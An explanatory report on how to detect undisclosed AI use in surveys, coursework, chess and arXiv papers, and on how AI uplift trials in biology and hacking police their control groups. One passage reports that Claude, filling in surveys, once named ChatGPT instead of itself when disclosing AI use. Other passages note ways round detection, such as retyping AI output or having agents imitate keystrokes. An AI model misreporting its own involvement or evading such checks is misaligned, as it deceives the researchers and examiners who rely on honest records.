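A working record relies less on memory. A version history stores timestamped copies of a document, so a teacher can see whether an essay grew over two weeks or was pasted in all at once. A keystroke log is more detailed and can capture every key press, deletion and pause.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, logged how 250 people answered a survey about drones and privacy. They recruited participants in July and August 2025 from Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online tasks. They told participants that the survey would record typing, clicks and mouse movements, and they paid everyone, including anyone they suspected of using AI. The table shows the five versions of the survey.

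| Version | Platform | Participants | Suspected AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 5 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 8% |
| Longer, 10 minutes | Prolific | 50 | 2% |
| Standard, with a request not to use AI | Prolific | 50 | 0% |
| Standard, 5 minutes | MTurk | 49 | 83.7% |
| Standard, with pasting disabled | MTurk | 51 | At least 27.5%, estimated differently |

A single paste was weak evidence of AI use, since 31% of participants in the first four versions copied or pasted something. Xu and Malkin flagged anyone who copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere. They also flagged people who pasted at least once for each open question, to catch those who had given a model a screenshot. One participant pasted text that included "Ask ChatGPT", from a button on the chatbot's page, and deleted those words before submitting.

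They also counted anyone who admitted using AI when asked at the end of the survey. They promised participants that the answer wouldn't affect payment, which is similar to the penalty-free admission periods some trials offer. On MTurk, 19 of the 41 people suspected in the standard version admitted it, while all five suspects on Prolific denied it.

Other signals were less useful. Counting how often people left the survey page classified 80% of participants correctly, compared with 77% for flagging nobody. Suspected AI users took longer than others, with a median of about ten minutes against six. The difference wasn't statistically significant, and it may reflect the platform, since most of the suspected users were on MTurk. Even so, the result casts doubt on treating fast completion as a sign of AI, which was common among the researchers that Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed.

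Asking people not to use AI may have helped. A page explained to participants why real opinions mattered and asked them to agree to answer without AI. The number of participants suspected of using AI fell from four in 50 to none, but even if the request had no effect, all four would fall in the same group by chance about 12% of the time. In an earlier experiment cited by Rilla and colleagues, up to 24% of online workers used a model after being explicitly asked not to.

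Disabling paste produced worse answers. Nearly 30% of participants gave useless ones, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Another 14% left no keystroke data, possibly because they had switched off the code that blocked pasting and recorded their typing. The 83.7% figure relied heavily on pastes, which the second version prevented, so the fall to 27.5% doesn't measure a reduction in AI use. Rilla and colleagues avoided part of this problem by blocking pastes but still logging attempts, and 4.7% of their participants tried to paste.

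None of these percentages can be checked against ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who used AI. Xu and Malkin wrote their rules after inspecting the same responses they then counted, so the experiment can't establish the rules' sensitivity or false positive rate. They had tried to get ground truth in a pilot by randomly assigning 88 student volunteers to use a model or not. But the students didn't behave like paid workers at home, and some pasted in answers of several paragraphs without shortening them. In the main experiment, two people who read the answers thought 11 of the flagged participants were genuine and suspected six others whom the rules had not flagged.

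The difference between the platforms is too large for such errors to explain. But about 41% of the MTurk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may have been working together. The Prolific figure is only four people and is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2% to 19%.

### What a record leaves out

Sehgal and colleagues used chat histories, which are a better record because they contain both the person's questions and the model's answers. They compared the times of ChatGPT messages with those of 712,930 submissions to Prolific studies and found an overlap in 12,564. They then had a language model read the overlapping messages, and it classified 7,100 submissions, or 1% of the total, as ones where ChatGPT had contributed to the answers. Counting every overlap as assistance would have wrongly included the other 5,464, where the person may have been using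 ChatGPT for something unrelated.

About half of the assisted submissions involved fixed-format answers such as choices or ratings. A participant can ask a chatbot which box to tick and then tick it without pasting any text. Xu and Malkin's rules would miss this, as would any detector that relies on the answers. Chat histories are also incomplete, since about three-quarters of the 408 workers regularly used other AI services whose records the researchers didn't have.

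Typing out an AI's answer also defeats a rule based on pasting. Xu and Malkin doubt that anyone would bother, because it takes as long as answering the survey. Their doubt is reasonable for a survey that pays $1.25, but a student who types 40 words a minute could copy out a 2,000-word essay in 50 minutes, which is much faster than writing one. An examiner might notice steady typing with few deletions, though a student who knows this can add pauses and mistakes.

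The more basic problem is that a record of typing doesn't show where the ideas came from. The imaginary NIH applicant who asked a model for a hypothesis and then wrote the proposal himself would have a convincing record, with false starts, rewritten paragraphs and weeks of drafts. The applicant who had a model polish her own handwritten notes would have a record showing one large paste. For a rule about original ideas, her notes would be better evidence than either version history.

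Software that fills in forms by itself creates another gap. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three such agents, and the text that Claude entered produced no keyboard events. An answer without any typing is suspicious, but a later version of the software could easily imitate key presses. For now, asking works surprisingly well. Claude disclosed the use of AI in 34 of the 35 surveys it completed, although in one of them it named ChatGPT instead of itself. It refused all 30 surveys that asked for answers without AI.

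Records also reveal much more than AI use. A keystroke log contains sentences the writer deleted, and a chat history may contain medical questions or complaints about an employer. Many people won't share them. Of 2,884 workers who qualified for the study that originally collected the chat histories, 767 completed it and donated theirs, and only 425 of those later shared their Prolific records too. Those who declined this second request used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. Refusal would still be hard to interpret in a contest, because an honest person has good reasons to keep such records private.

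### Explaining the work or doing it again

In an oral examination, the examiner can ask why the author chose one method over another, or what would change if an assumption were wrong, and can follow up on a vague answer. RITSEC's organisers similarly asked suspected teams how they had solved particular challenges. Teams could use a model to write those explanations, but this is harder to do in a live conversation. Rilla and colleagues also suggest live spoken answers for online studies, though they warn that recording them raises privacy concerns.

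An oral examination tests whether someone understands the work now. A student who had a model write an essay on Monday can study it until Friday and explain it well. An honest scientist may have forgotten why she chose a sample size a year ago, and a nervous student or one speaking a second language may explain his own work badly. This limitation matters less to a university, which mainly wants to know what the student has learned and can grade the conversation itself. It matters more to the Nebula Awards, because an author who understands every sentence of an AI-written novel is still ineligible.

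Oral examinations take a lot of staff time. At 15 minutes each, 200 students would need 50 hours from one examiner, or 100 staff hours if a second examiner sat in to make the marking fairer. A contest can question only its leaders, but this may still take many hours. BYUCTF's organisers had to go through about 75 teams to fill a top ten, which would have taken almost 19 hours at 15 minutes per team. Chirikov also objects that supervised tests cover only skills that people can show in a short time, while research universities also teach work that takes weeks.

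An examiner who doubts an explanation can have the person do a similar task under supervision. A worse second result is weaker evidence than it looks, because examiners tend to pick people who have just done unusually well. Suppose an honest contestant usually scores about 60, give or take 10, and wins with an 80. She should expect about 60 on the repeat, but the 20-point drop will look suspicious. In a field of 1,000 people like her, about 23 would score 80 or more on any given day by luck. It would be fairer to compare the repeat with her earlier supervised results, if she has any, and better to set several short tasks than one.

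Timing matters too, because a supervised repeat within a few days would be a fairer test of who did the homework than a later exam. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* (2026) describes a working paper that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months and found that AI raised homework scores by 18% and lowered closed-book exam scores by 20%. If a school saw a gap like this in one pupil's results, some of it would exist because he had learned less by relying on AI. His exam score would therefore understate what he could have done unaided when the homework was set, which would make the gap weaker evidence that AI had done it.

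## How strong the evidence must be before someone is disqualified

A gap between homework and exam marks, a detector's flag, or a run of engine-like moves each makes AI assistance more likely. The probability that someone cheated also depends on how common cheating is. Whoever decides the case must consider both the evidence and this base rate, then choose how much risk of punishing an innocent person to accept.

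### From a score to the odds of guilt

Bayes' rule combines them. In odds form, it is

odds of guilt after the test = odds of guilt before the test × (s / f)

where s is the test's sensitivity and f is its false positive rate. The fraction s/f, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times as likely a cheat is to be flagged as an honest person.

For the z-score of 3.54 that Regan discusses in *Cheating Detection and Player Estimation*, f is 1/5,000. If every cheater scores at least that high, s is 1 and the likelihood ratio is 5,000. The table applies this ratio to his estimates of how common cheating is. The last column instead assumes that only one cheater in ten scores that high.

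| Share of players who cheat | Odds of guilt if every cheat reaches 3.54 | Odds of guilt if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| In person, 1 in 10,000 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 20 |
| In person, 1 in 5,000 | Even | 1 to 10 |
| Online, 1 in 200 | 25 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| Online, 1 in 50 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

If a test catches fewer cheats, the odds that a flagged player cheated should be weaker, though Regan disagrees. His example is a z-score of 4 online, where 2% of players cheat. Among 30,000 players there are 600 cheats and about one honest player who scores that high by luck, so the odds are 600 to 1. If the test caught only a tenth of the cheats, the odds should fall to 60 to 1, because a z-score is defined by how rarely honest players reach it, and about one in 32,000 reaches 4 however many cheats the test catches. Regan argues that the test would generally also be only a tenth as likely to flag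 the lucky player, which would leave the odds at 600 to 1.

This may matter less in practice. In *The Doomsday Argument in Chess* (2020), Regan says that the base rate of 1 in 10,000 rests on dozens of known cases over a decade. Many of those players were probably noticed because they played implausibly well. If the figure mostly counts flagrant cheats, it is more reasonable to assume that they all score high.

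Other experts give very different base rates. Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion and FIDE's deputy president, said in 2022 that cheating must occur in about 1 in 10,000 online games, according to Chicago Booth. His figure counts games and Regan's counts players, but that difference probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

The choice of base rate matters in Hikaru Nakamura's case. Vladimir Kramnik's argument about Nakamura's streak is an example of the prosecutor's fallacy, which confuses the chance that an honest player would get a result with the chance that a player who got it is honest. *Kramnik vs Nakamura* (Maharaj, Polson and Sokolov, 2024) starts from Anand's figure and puts the probability that Nakamura had not cheated at 99.6%. This implies a likelihood ratio of about 40 in favor of cheating. With that ratio and a base rate of 1 in 50, the odds of guilt would be close to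 even. Turk and Polson call the result robust across plausible base rates, so they presumably don't consider 1 in 50 plausible for Nakamura. That is reasonable for a player whose games Chess.com has examined so closely, but the 99.6% still depends mostly on the assumed base rate.

### Searching for outliers

In one week of January 2013, a website that collects tournament games published games by 1,010 players. *The Crown Game Affair* (2013) points out that anyone who searched them all should have expected to find a result with odds of 1,000 to 1 against it. Statisticians call this the look-elsewhere effect.

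Bayes' rule already accounts for searching many players, provided the base rate describes everyone searched. Among 5,000 in-person players, we would expect one cheat and one honest player to score above 3.54, so the odds in the table are even. It would be a mistake to search all 5,000, find the outlier and report odds of 5,000 to 1, as if no one else had been tested.

Searching one player's career for a suspicious result does weaken the evidence. An honest player who enters 20 tournaments has about one chance in 250 of reaching 3.54 in at least one of them. If an accuser presents only the player's highest-scoring tournament, the likelihood ratio is at most 250, and the highest odds of cheating in the table fall to about 5 to 1, from 100 to 1.

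A federation must also consider how many innocent people it will punish, even if most of its verdicts are right. If FIDE banned everyone with a z-score of 4.265, it would wrongly punish about one player a year, which Regan thinks is too many. If 1% of online players cheat, as he assumes for this example, 99.9% of online bans at that score would be correct. But Lichess, a free chess website, hosted 75 million games a month in 2020, and at that volume even a threshold of 5.00 would catch honest players. Websites must therefore either let more cheats escape or accept more wrongful bans, which are easier to defend if the bans are shorter.

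### A thousand essays

Suppose a university's detector flags 80% of AI-assisted essays and 1% of unassisted ones. An AI-assisted essay is then 80 times as likely to be flagged as an unassisted one, a likelihood ratio of 80.

If AI wrote 100 of 1,000 essays, the detector flags 80 of them and 9 of the 900 human ones, so about one flag in ten is wrong. If AI wrote only 10, the detector flags 8 of them and about 10 of the 990 human ones, so more than half the flags are wrong. The detector has the same error rates in both cases, and the university usually doesn't know which case it is in.

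With a base rate of 1%, the odds of guilt are about 0.8 to 1 after one flagged essay. A second flagged essay by the same student multiplies those odds by 80 again, to 65 to 1, but only if the detector's errors are independent. If the detector flagged the first essay because of how the student naturally writes, it will probably flag the second for the same reason.

A better detector helps much more. With a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, one flag would give odds of about 80 to 1 that AI wrote the flagged essay, even if AI wrote only 1% of all the essays. The university would still need to know that this rate holds for the student's kind of writing and for essays edited with AI in ways its rules allow.

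### FIDE's thresholds

Honest players exceed FIDE's in-person threshold of 5.00 about once in 3.5 million performances and its online threshold of 4.25 about once in 100,000. The regulations aim for final odds of about 1,000 to 1 that a player who exceeds the threshold cheated. Regan's base rates give odds of between 350 and 700 to 1 in person, and between roughly 450 and 1,900 to 1 online.

These odds again assume that every cheater scores above the threshold. If one in-person player in 10,000 cheats, at least 29% of cheaters must score above 5.00 for the odds to reach 100 to 1. Sébastien Feller's z-score never exceeded 3.37, even in the four games for which his accomplice confessed to supplying moves.

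FIDE wants its verdicts to meet the standard of "comfortable satisfaction" used by the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). FIDE's *Annex 7.8.2*, an earlier version of its rules, places this standard between a balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt, without giving a number. Regan interprets it as 99% to 99.9% confidence and prefers 99.5%, or one wrong decision in 200. That threshold suits a federation that considers banning an honest player about 200 times as bad as clearing a cheat. He adds that the required confidence should depend on how serious the consequences are.

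FIDE accepts a score of 2.50 in support of other evidence. Honest players reach that score about once in 161 performances, so it is at most 161 times as likely from a cheat as from an honest player. For the final odds of cheating to reach 100 to 1, the other evidence must already have raised the probability to at least 38% or so. If one player in 5,000 cheats, that evidence must be about 3,000 times as common among cheats as among honest players. A phone hidden in a shoe could well meet that standard, but strange clothes would not.

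Regan nevertheless argues that unusual clothing can strengthen a case. He imagines a player with a z-score of 4.265 who wore a bulky sweater on a hot day. If only 1,000 players a year do anything comparable, an honest one will reach that score about once a century, so it is unlikely to have happened this year. Regan also imagines a defence lawyer replying that nobody knows whether cheats wear such sweaters more often than other players do. The lawyer has the better argument, because if cheats don't, the sweater is equally rare in both groups and the odds stay at 10 to 1. Banning players only when a high score coincides with something this unusual would reduce the number of wrongful bans each year, but it wouldn't make this player any more likely to be guilty.

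Another problem, which Peter Gerdes raised in a comment on Regan's post, is that investigators may find a high score first and then look for something odd about the player. Regan replied that the suspicion came first in the real case behind his example. The order matters because investigators who look hard enough can find something odd about almost anyone.

### Who has to prove what

Normally FIDE must prove that a player cheated, but above the thresholds the player must "show his or her innocence". This rule is fairly new. Regan wrote in June 2020 that FIDE still required other evidence alongside the statistics, but FIDE's *AC Regulations 2022* (2022) already contained the rule.

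Without the presumption, a cheat whom nobody searched could always claim that there was no device. This is a particular problem online, where nobody can search the player. Tornelo's *International sports law and chess* explains that other sports also have offences for which the athlete must rebut a presumption of guilt. Under FIDE's earlier rules, the player had to rebut the presumption only on a balance of probability, a lower standard than FIDE itself had to meet.

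The main objection to disqualifying a player on statistics alone is that an innocent player may have no evidence to offer in their defense. When players accused Borislav Ivanov based on his moves, StatsChat's *Statistical evidence and cheating at chess* (2013) warned that without physical evidence it is "essentially impossible for an innocent person to mount a defense". The comparison with doping in other sports is also imperfect, because a laboratory finds a substance in the athlete's body, whereas a z-score measures how far a player's results differ from a model's prediction. Regan's software isn't public, so a player can't easily check that prediction.

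Some innocent players could defend themselves. A junior could use recent supervised games to show that her rating was out of date, and another player could show that he had prepared a long opening at home. But someone who simply had the best week of his life couldn't prove it was luck.

Reversing the burden of proof at a score of 5.00 is defensible if honest players' scores follow the bell curve that far out, since very few of them would be presumed to have cheated by chance. Barnes and Hernandez-Castro give a reason to doubt that assumption, because they found 92 suspicious players in games from before engine cheating was practical. FIDE could reduce the risk to honest players by giving the accused player's expert the model's move-by-move probabilities and by testing the player again under supervision.

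### Kramnik's public accusations

FIDE's rules allow a player to report a suspicion privately to an arbiter during a competition. They prohibit accusations without reasonable grounds and treat a complaint based only on someone playing above their rating as manifestly unfounded.

FIDE's *Case no. 12/2025* (2026) concerns posts on X from September 2023 to October 2025 in which Kramnik voiced his suspicions of cheating. Many were about Titled Tuesday, Chess.com's weekly blitz tournament, which he called "Cheating Tuesdays". In May 2024 he published a list of 12 leading players under a similar heading. He repeatedly questioned how the American grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky had come to have an engine running on a second monitor. Kramnik said he was publishing statistics and asking for an investigation, and was not responsible for what others concluded.

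The Czech grandmaster David Navara told FIDE that the accusations had caused panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Kramnik denies having accused him. Naroditsky said in his last livestream that whenever he did well, people now assumed "the worst of intentions". He died in October 2025 at 29. FOX 29's *Chess federation suspends Kramnik for public cheating allegations against Daniel Naroditsky* cites a toxicology report that attributed his death to an abnormal heartbeat caused by an accidental overdose. Kramnik called the death a tragedy and objected to attempts to link him to it, and FIDE's Fair Play Commission did not claim that his posts had caused it.

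The Fair Play Commission asked several experts to examine Kramnik's claims. Regan found no evidence of cheating in Nakamura's or Naroditsky's Titled Tuesday games. David Smerdon, a grandmaster and researcher, applied Kramnik's parameters to the top 50 blitz players on Chess.com and found their streaks consistent with normal variation. Kramnik objected that he had studied "overperforming streaks", not winning streaks, and refused to answer the investigators' questions.

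On 3 July 2026, FIDE's ethics commission unanimously found Kramnik guilty of bullying and of failing in his duty as a role model. By a majority, it found that he had made unjustified and reckless accusations. The commission could not establish that his method was unreliable, because he had never fully disclosed it. But it considered an undisclosed, unvalidated method an inadequate basis for naming people in public. The majority held that even if his analysis justified a private inquiry, it did not justify public accusations. The panel's chairman, Khaled Arfa, dissented on this point, arguing that publishing statistics is not in itself an accusation.

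Besides the two-year ban, half of it suspended, the commission ordered 12 months of unpaid work for the chess community. The Fair Play Commission had asked for a four-year ban and a €25,000 fine. Kramnik said later that month that he had appealed to the CAS, according to the Russian news site Life.ru (2026). No outcome seems to be public yet.

### Students who challenged the verdict

Universities have punished students on weaker evidence than FIDE requires. In autumn 2024, Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York, submitted a history essay that he had worked on with tutors from the university's programme for students with autism and related disorders. The detection software Turnitin gave it an AI score of 100%, which is the share of the text it classified as AI-generated, not the probability that the classification was correct. LCW's *Court rules that university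 must expunge record for student* (2026) reports that Newby's professor gave him a zero and accused him of using Grammarly to generate text.

Adelphi ordered Newby to attend a plagiarism workshop and rejected his appeal. A second finding could have led to expulsion, so his parents hired a lawyer. On 28 January 2026, a state judge called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered it to expunge his record, Newsday reported. The type of lawsuit he brought tests whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, so the ruling establishes only that Adelphi had no good basis for its finding. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* goes further and describes the ruling as a finding that he did not use AI.

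Other students have successfully challenged penalties for suspected AI use. In June 2026, the Supreme Court of Tatarstan, Russia, confirmed that a university had unlawfully expelled a linguistics student whom it suspected of using AI for her thesis, according to the legal news agency RAPSI (2026). Wallace (2026) reports in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments* that in October, a student at the University of Houston-Downtown successfully appealed an F for allegedly AI-generated work.

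Courts have also upheld some punishments. *AI controversy costs Dubai student his place in master's programme* (Ali, 2026) reports that a Dubai court confirmed a master's student's dismissal over an AI-written thesis with fabricated references. A fabricated reference is stronger evidence than a detector score because anyone can check whether the cited work exists, but it still may not prove fraud. *AI use in a thesis is not always fraud, highest court rules* (Cursor, 2026) reports that the Dutch Council of State cleared one student whose thesis contained details invented by an AI model, but did not clear two others accused of AI fraud.

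We can't estimate from these cases how often universities wrongly punish students. Newby's family could pay a lawyer, while a student who received a zero on one essay might reasonably accept it. Newspapers are also more likely to report an appeal that succeeds. The Adelphi case shows that an internal appeal can fail to correct a finding that a judge later considers baseless.

### arXiv's rule on unchecked output

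arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before peer review, avoids having to prove AI use at all. In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose paper contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. FlowingData (2026) quotes his reasoning that such evidence means "we can't trust anything in the paper". Scientists may still use models to draft, edit or analyse, as The Next Web notes.

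arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, gave CERN Courier (2026) two examples of such evidence: references to papers that don't exist, and a leftover note from the model telling the author to fill in the real numbers from an experiment. An honest author might copy one faulty reference from somebody else's bibliography, but hardly anyone would write the second by hand. The likelihood ratio is therefore so high that the base rate barely matters.

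arXiv also uses a detection algorithm, but only to find suspect papers. If it selects ten and nine are innocent, moderators can discover this by looking up the references. A university that relies on a detector score alone has no comparable way to find its mistakes.

Such a demanding standard would catch very few people under a total ban like the Nebula Awards', because an author who reads the model's text before submitting it can remove the evidence. This is less of a problem for arXiv, which wants authors to read the text. Under its rule, as with FIDE's penalty for refusing a scan, the evidence is the offence itself, so nobody has to infer what else the person did.

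After the first year of the penalty, some authors must submit work that has already passed peer review, typically three times, before arXiv lifts all restrictions. arXiv generally holds responsible every co-author who agreed to be listed. For a collaboration of thousands, it instead relies on the group to identify and punish whoever posted the paper.

Research integrity experts welcomed the rule but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026). Sigurðsson also expects detection tools to become outdated quickly as models improve and authors adapt. If models stop inventing references, moderators will lose one of the clearest signs that authors never read their own papers.

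## How uplift studies keep AI away from the control group

If control participants secretly use AI, researchers can do little to repair the comparison afterwards, so they rely mainly on prevention, as exam halls do. But some uplift studies last for weeks, and participants go home every day to their own phones, which makes prevention harder than in an exam hall.

### Why developers and governments run these studies

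Until 2025, AI developers could rule out some dangers with benchmarks, sets of test questions that a model answers by itself. A model that knew less virology than virologists seemed unlikely to be much use to a would-be bioterrorist. Then OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, as a co-author of a large laboratory trial recalls in a post for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. But a high score doesn't mean that a novice can do anything dangerous with the model. The novice may ask the wrong question or believe a wrong answer, and still has to carry out the procedure by hand. An uplift study therefore measures what people achieve when they use the model.

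Developers have acted on such results. Anthropic ran a trial in which people planned how someone might acquire a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as the control group, and those with Claude Sonnet 4 did 1.70 times as well, according to the comparison of past studies in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) notes that the result contributed to Anthropic's decision to give Opus 4 a stricter safety designation. Hacking is the other main worry, and every member of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, has published a safety framework that names advanced cyber threats as a key risk.

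Governments also want this evidence. Paskov and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires evaluations of the most capable models, and New York and California require developers to report their safety evaluations publicly. The UK government's AI Security Institute commissioned the research institute RAND to test whether AI helps less skilled attackers break into computer systems.

The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and developers launched four new frontier models while it was running. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so trial results usually arrive too late for the models tested. The METR post therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year, mainly to check whether quicker benchmarks still predict what people can do.

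### How a randomised trial works

Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, ran the trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the 153 participants, recruited around Boston, as mostly undergraduates with little or no laboratory experience. An independent statistician used a public source of random numbers to assign 77 of them to work with AI and 76 to work without it, so that nobody could steer a promising volunteer into one group. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, both groups attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus, using non-pathogenic stand-ins. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions.

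Random assignment spreads talent, diligence and prior knowledge across the groups by chance, so a large enough difference in their results probably comes from the AI. The standard error of the estimated uplift is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀)

where p₁ and n₁ are the success rate and size of the treatment group, and p₀ and n₀ are those of the control group. In the task that involved keeping cells alive, 53 of 77 people with AI succeeded, compared with 42 of 76 without it. The estimated uplift is about 14 percentage points, with a standard error of about 8, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to 28 or so.

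Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With only nine successes, they estimate that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. When they pooled all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

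Participants inevitably knew which group they were in, but the people who assessed their samples did not, because two coordinators collected the samples and mixed the groups together before testing. This keeps assessors' expectations from affecting the results, but participants' expectations still can. Someone who thinks AI is a great help may try harder with it or give up sooner without it.

Researchers normally count everyone in the group they were randomly assigned to, including people who quit or break the rules, because moving or removing people could make the groups less alike. But this means a control participant who secretly used AI still counts toward the control average, which is why it is so important to prevent that use.

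### What three other trials found

Zhang and colleagues, mainly from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, measured a much larger effect. They set 57 novices difficult biology problems on a computer, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Answers were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it, with a plausible range of 2.63 to 6.87. The difference from Active Site's result probably has more to do with the type of task than with how either team policed its control group. A model can't do physical lab work, but it can answer a written question almost unaided, and in this study models working alone often beat the novices using them.

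*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest et al., 2026) reports a study for the UK AI Security Institute in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026, half of them with AI. Most estimated effects were statistically insignificant. On the easiest chain of attacks, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 points among people with a technical background. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI.

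The fourth study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), was a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. Four people with AI and three without it completed every step of a three-day procedure with bacteria within two attempts. A chemical test then confirmed the product for three of the people with AI and two of those without it. Each person accounts for 20 percentage points in a group of five, so the pilot was too small to show how large the uplift was. It was more useful as a rehearsal, which is how the researchers treat it.

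### What controls could use, and what stood in their way

Hong and colleagues wrote the most detailed rules. Their control participants could use search engines, videos, online textbooks and scientific databases. They could read forums and social media but not post there, and the researchers blocked email and messaging apps. The trial was meant to represent a novice working alone, and a participant who could write to a biologist would have had help from a human expert instead of an AI.

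Everyone worked on laptops and phones that the researchers supplied, and AI was blocked on both the devices and the network. The blocks covered chatbot sites and AI summaries on search pages, but a personal phone would get around them. The two groups worked in separate rooms, though participants recruited from the same universities could still discuss the work elsewhere.

The larger gap was the time outside the sessions, since the 39 four-hour sessions covered only about one hour in nine of the eight weeks. For the rest, the researchers relied on a rule that controls were not to use AI for help and neither group was to study for the tasks at home by any means. The ban on home study is a good idea because controls don't have to work out whether a particular website counts as AI.

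Some features of the trial may have made the rule harder to keep. Every participant took a four-hour course in using language models before assignment. This gave the groups the same training, but it also taught 76 people to use a tool that the researchers then denied them. Between the second and eighth weeks, controls became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while participants who had AI became less convinced that it did.

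Zhang and colleagues relied more on instructions, telling controls to use Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out the AI summary. AtCoder gives contestants similar advice, and it has the same weakness: people have to remember it at every search. Ten of the 57 participants also alternated between tasks with AI and tasks without it. Comparing people with themselves removes differences in ability, which is valuable in such a small group. But a participant could learn something about viruses from a model in one task and use that knowledge in the next task, done without AI, without breaking any rule.

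At Los Alamos, the researchers kept participants apart so that they couldn't copy each other, and watched them throughout the laboratory work. The controls could use only non-AI sources online. However, an expert stepped in when anyone in either group got stuck. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without it finished. After the expert's help and a second attempt, the totals were four and three. More controls needed a second attempt, so the help may well have narrowed the gap. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that their control group's success shouldn't be taken as a measure of what novices can do alone.

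In their summary of the RAND trial, Aguirre and colleagues say only that the control groups lacked AI access. How well this was enforced may not have mattered much for the harder challenges, since chatbots in 2025 hardly helped anyone finish them, but it would matter a great deal now. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report that Claude Code, an AI agent that can run commands on a user's computer, solved each of the same challenges in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. The human participants had been given eight hours. If RAND repeated its trial today, a control participant who used such an agent on a private laptop could finish every challenge in a morning.

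### How researchers checked

Active Site's monitoring software recorded which websites and applications people used on the supplied devices. It couldn't record what they did at home, so the researchers also surveyed participants when they finished or left the study. Of the 76 controls, 65 said they had never used AI, two said they had used it once, and two said they had used it occasionally, in no more than a quarter of sessions. The other seven gave no answer, because they had withdrawn or the researchers had lost touch with them.

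These answers are hard to interpret because the survey asked about any use of an AI tool during the study, not just use for the laboratory tasks. It is hard to believe that 65 of 69 people, most of them undergraduates, never used ChatGPT during eight weeks of summer 2025. They presumably took the question to mean help with the study, but some may have taken it more literally.

Four of the 69 who answered, or about 6%, reported using AI. If the 69 under-reported AI use as much as a list experiment suggested the Vietnamese students under-reported cheating, the true share would be about 14%. The share would be similar if everyone who answered was truthful and all seven who didn't answer had used AI. Neither is a good estimate, but both are more cautious than taking 6% at face value.

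Hong and colleagues repeated their analysis without the four controls who admitted using AI, and none of their conclusions changed. The trial had so few successes that almost nothing those four did could have made the main result significant. In the most extreme case, all four would have been among the five controls who completed the core tasks. Removing them would leave one success among 72 controls against four among 77 participants with AI, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that favourable to AI about one time in five.

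The trial also had a second analysis, restricted to people who followed the protocol, which the researchers defined by attendance and use of the study's own resources. This analysis did not check for hidden AI use, so a control participant who attended every session and asked a chatbot for advice each evening would have qualified.

Zhang and colleagues logged every request to the AI models on their study platform. This let them detect control participants who used the study's own AI tool during a task meant to be done without AI, but not those who opened ChatGPT in another tab, which is the more obvious way to cheat. They acknowledge that they can't rule this out, but argue that it was unlikely because most people doing the written tasks were staff who worked in person and were paid by the hour, with no reward for good answers.

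That argument is reasonable for the people it describes, but they were a minority. Ten participants did the written tasks, and the other 47 did the coding tasks. A few participants also found some of the benchmark questions posted in full online. The researchers stopped using one benchmark early. For another, they asked participants not to look at the answers and had to trust them to comply.

The table compares the four trials.

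| Trial | What controls could use | Barriers to AI | Checks on controls | Reported AI use among controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues (Active Site) | Most websites; forums to read only; no email or messaging | Blocks on supplied devices and on the network; separate rooms | Monitoring software on supplied devices; exit survey | 4 of 76 admitted it; 7 gave no answer |
| Zhang and colleagues (Scale AI, SecureBio) | Internet search without AI summaries | Instructions | Log of AI requests on the study platform | Use elsewhere not ruled out |
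| Aguirre and colleagues (RAND) | Not specified in the summary | Not specified in the summary | Not specified in the summary | Not specified in the summary |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues (Los Alamos) | Non-AI sources online; an expert when stuck | Participants kept apart | Observers in the laboratory, mainly for safety and data collection | No figure |

Los Alamos had the closest supervision, and its observers would probably have noticed anyone consulting a phone, but nobody was watching during the procedure's overnight waits. Active Site had the strongest technical barriers and is the only one of the four with a figure for AI use in its control group. The figure is imperfect, but readers can at least check the result against it.

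### Letting people admit it

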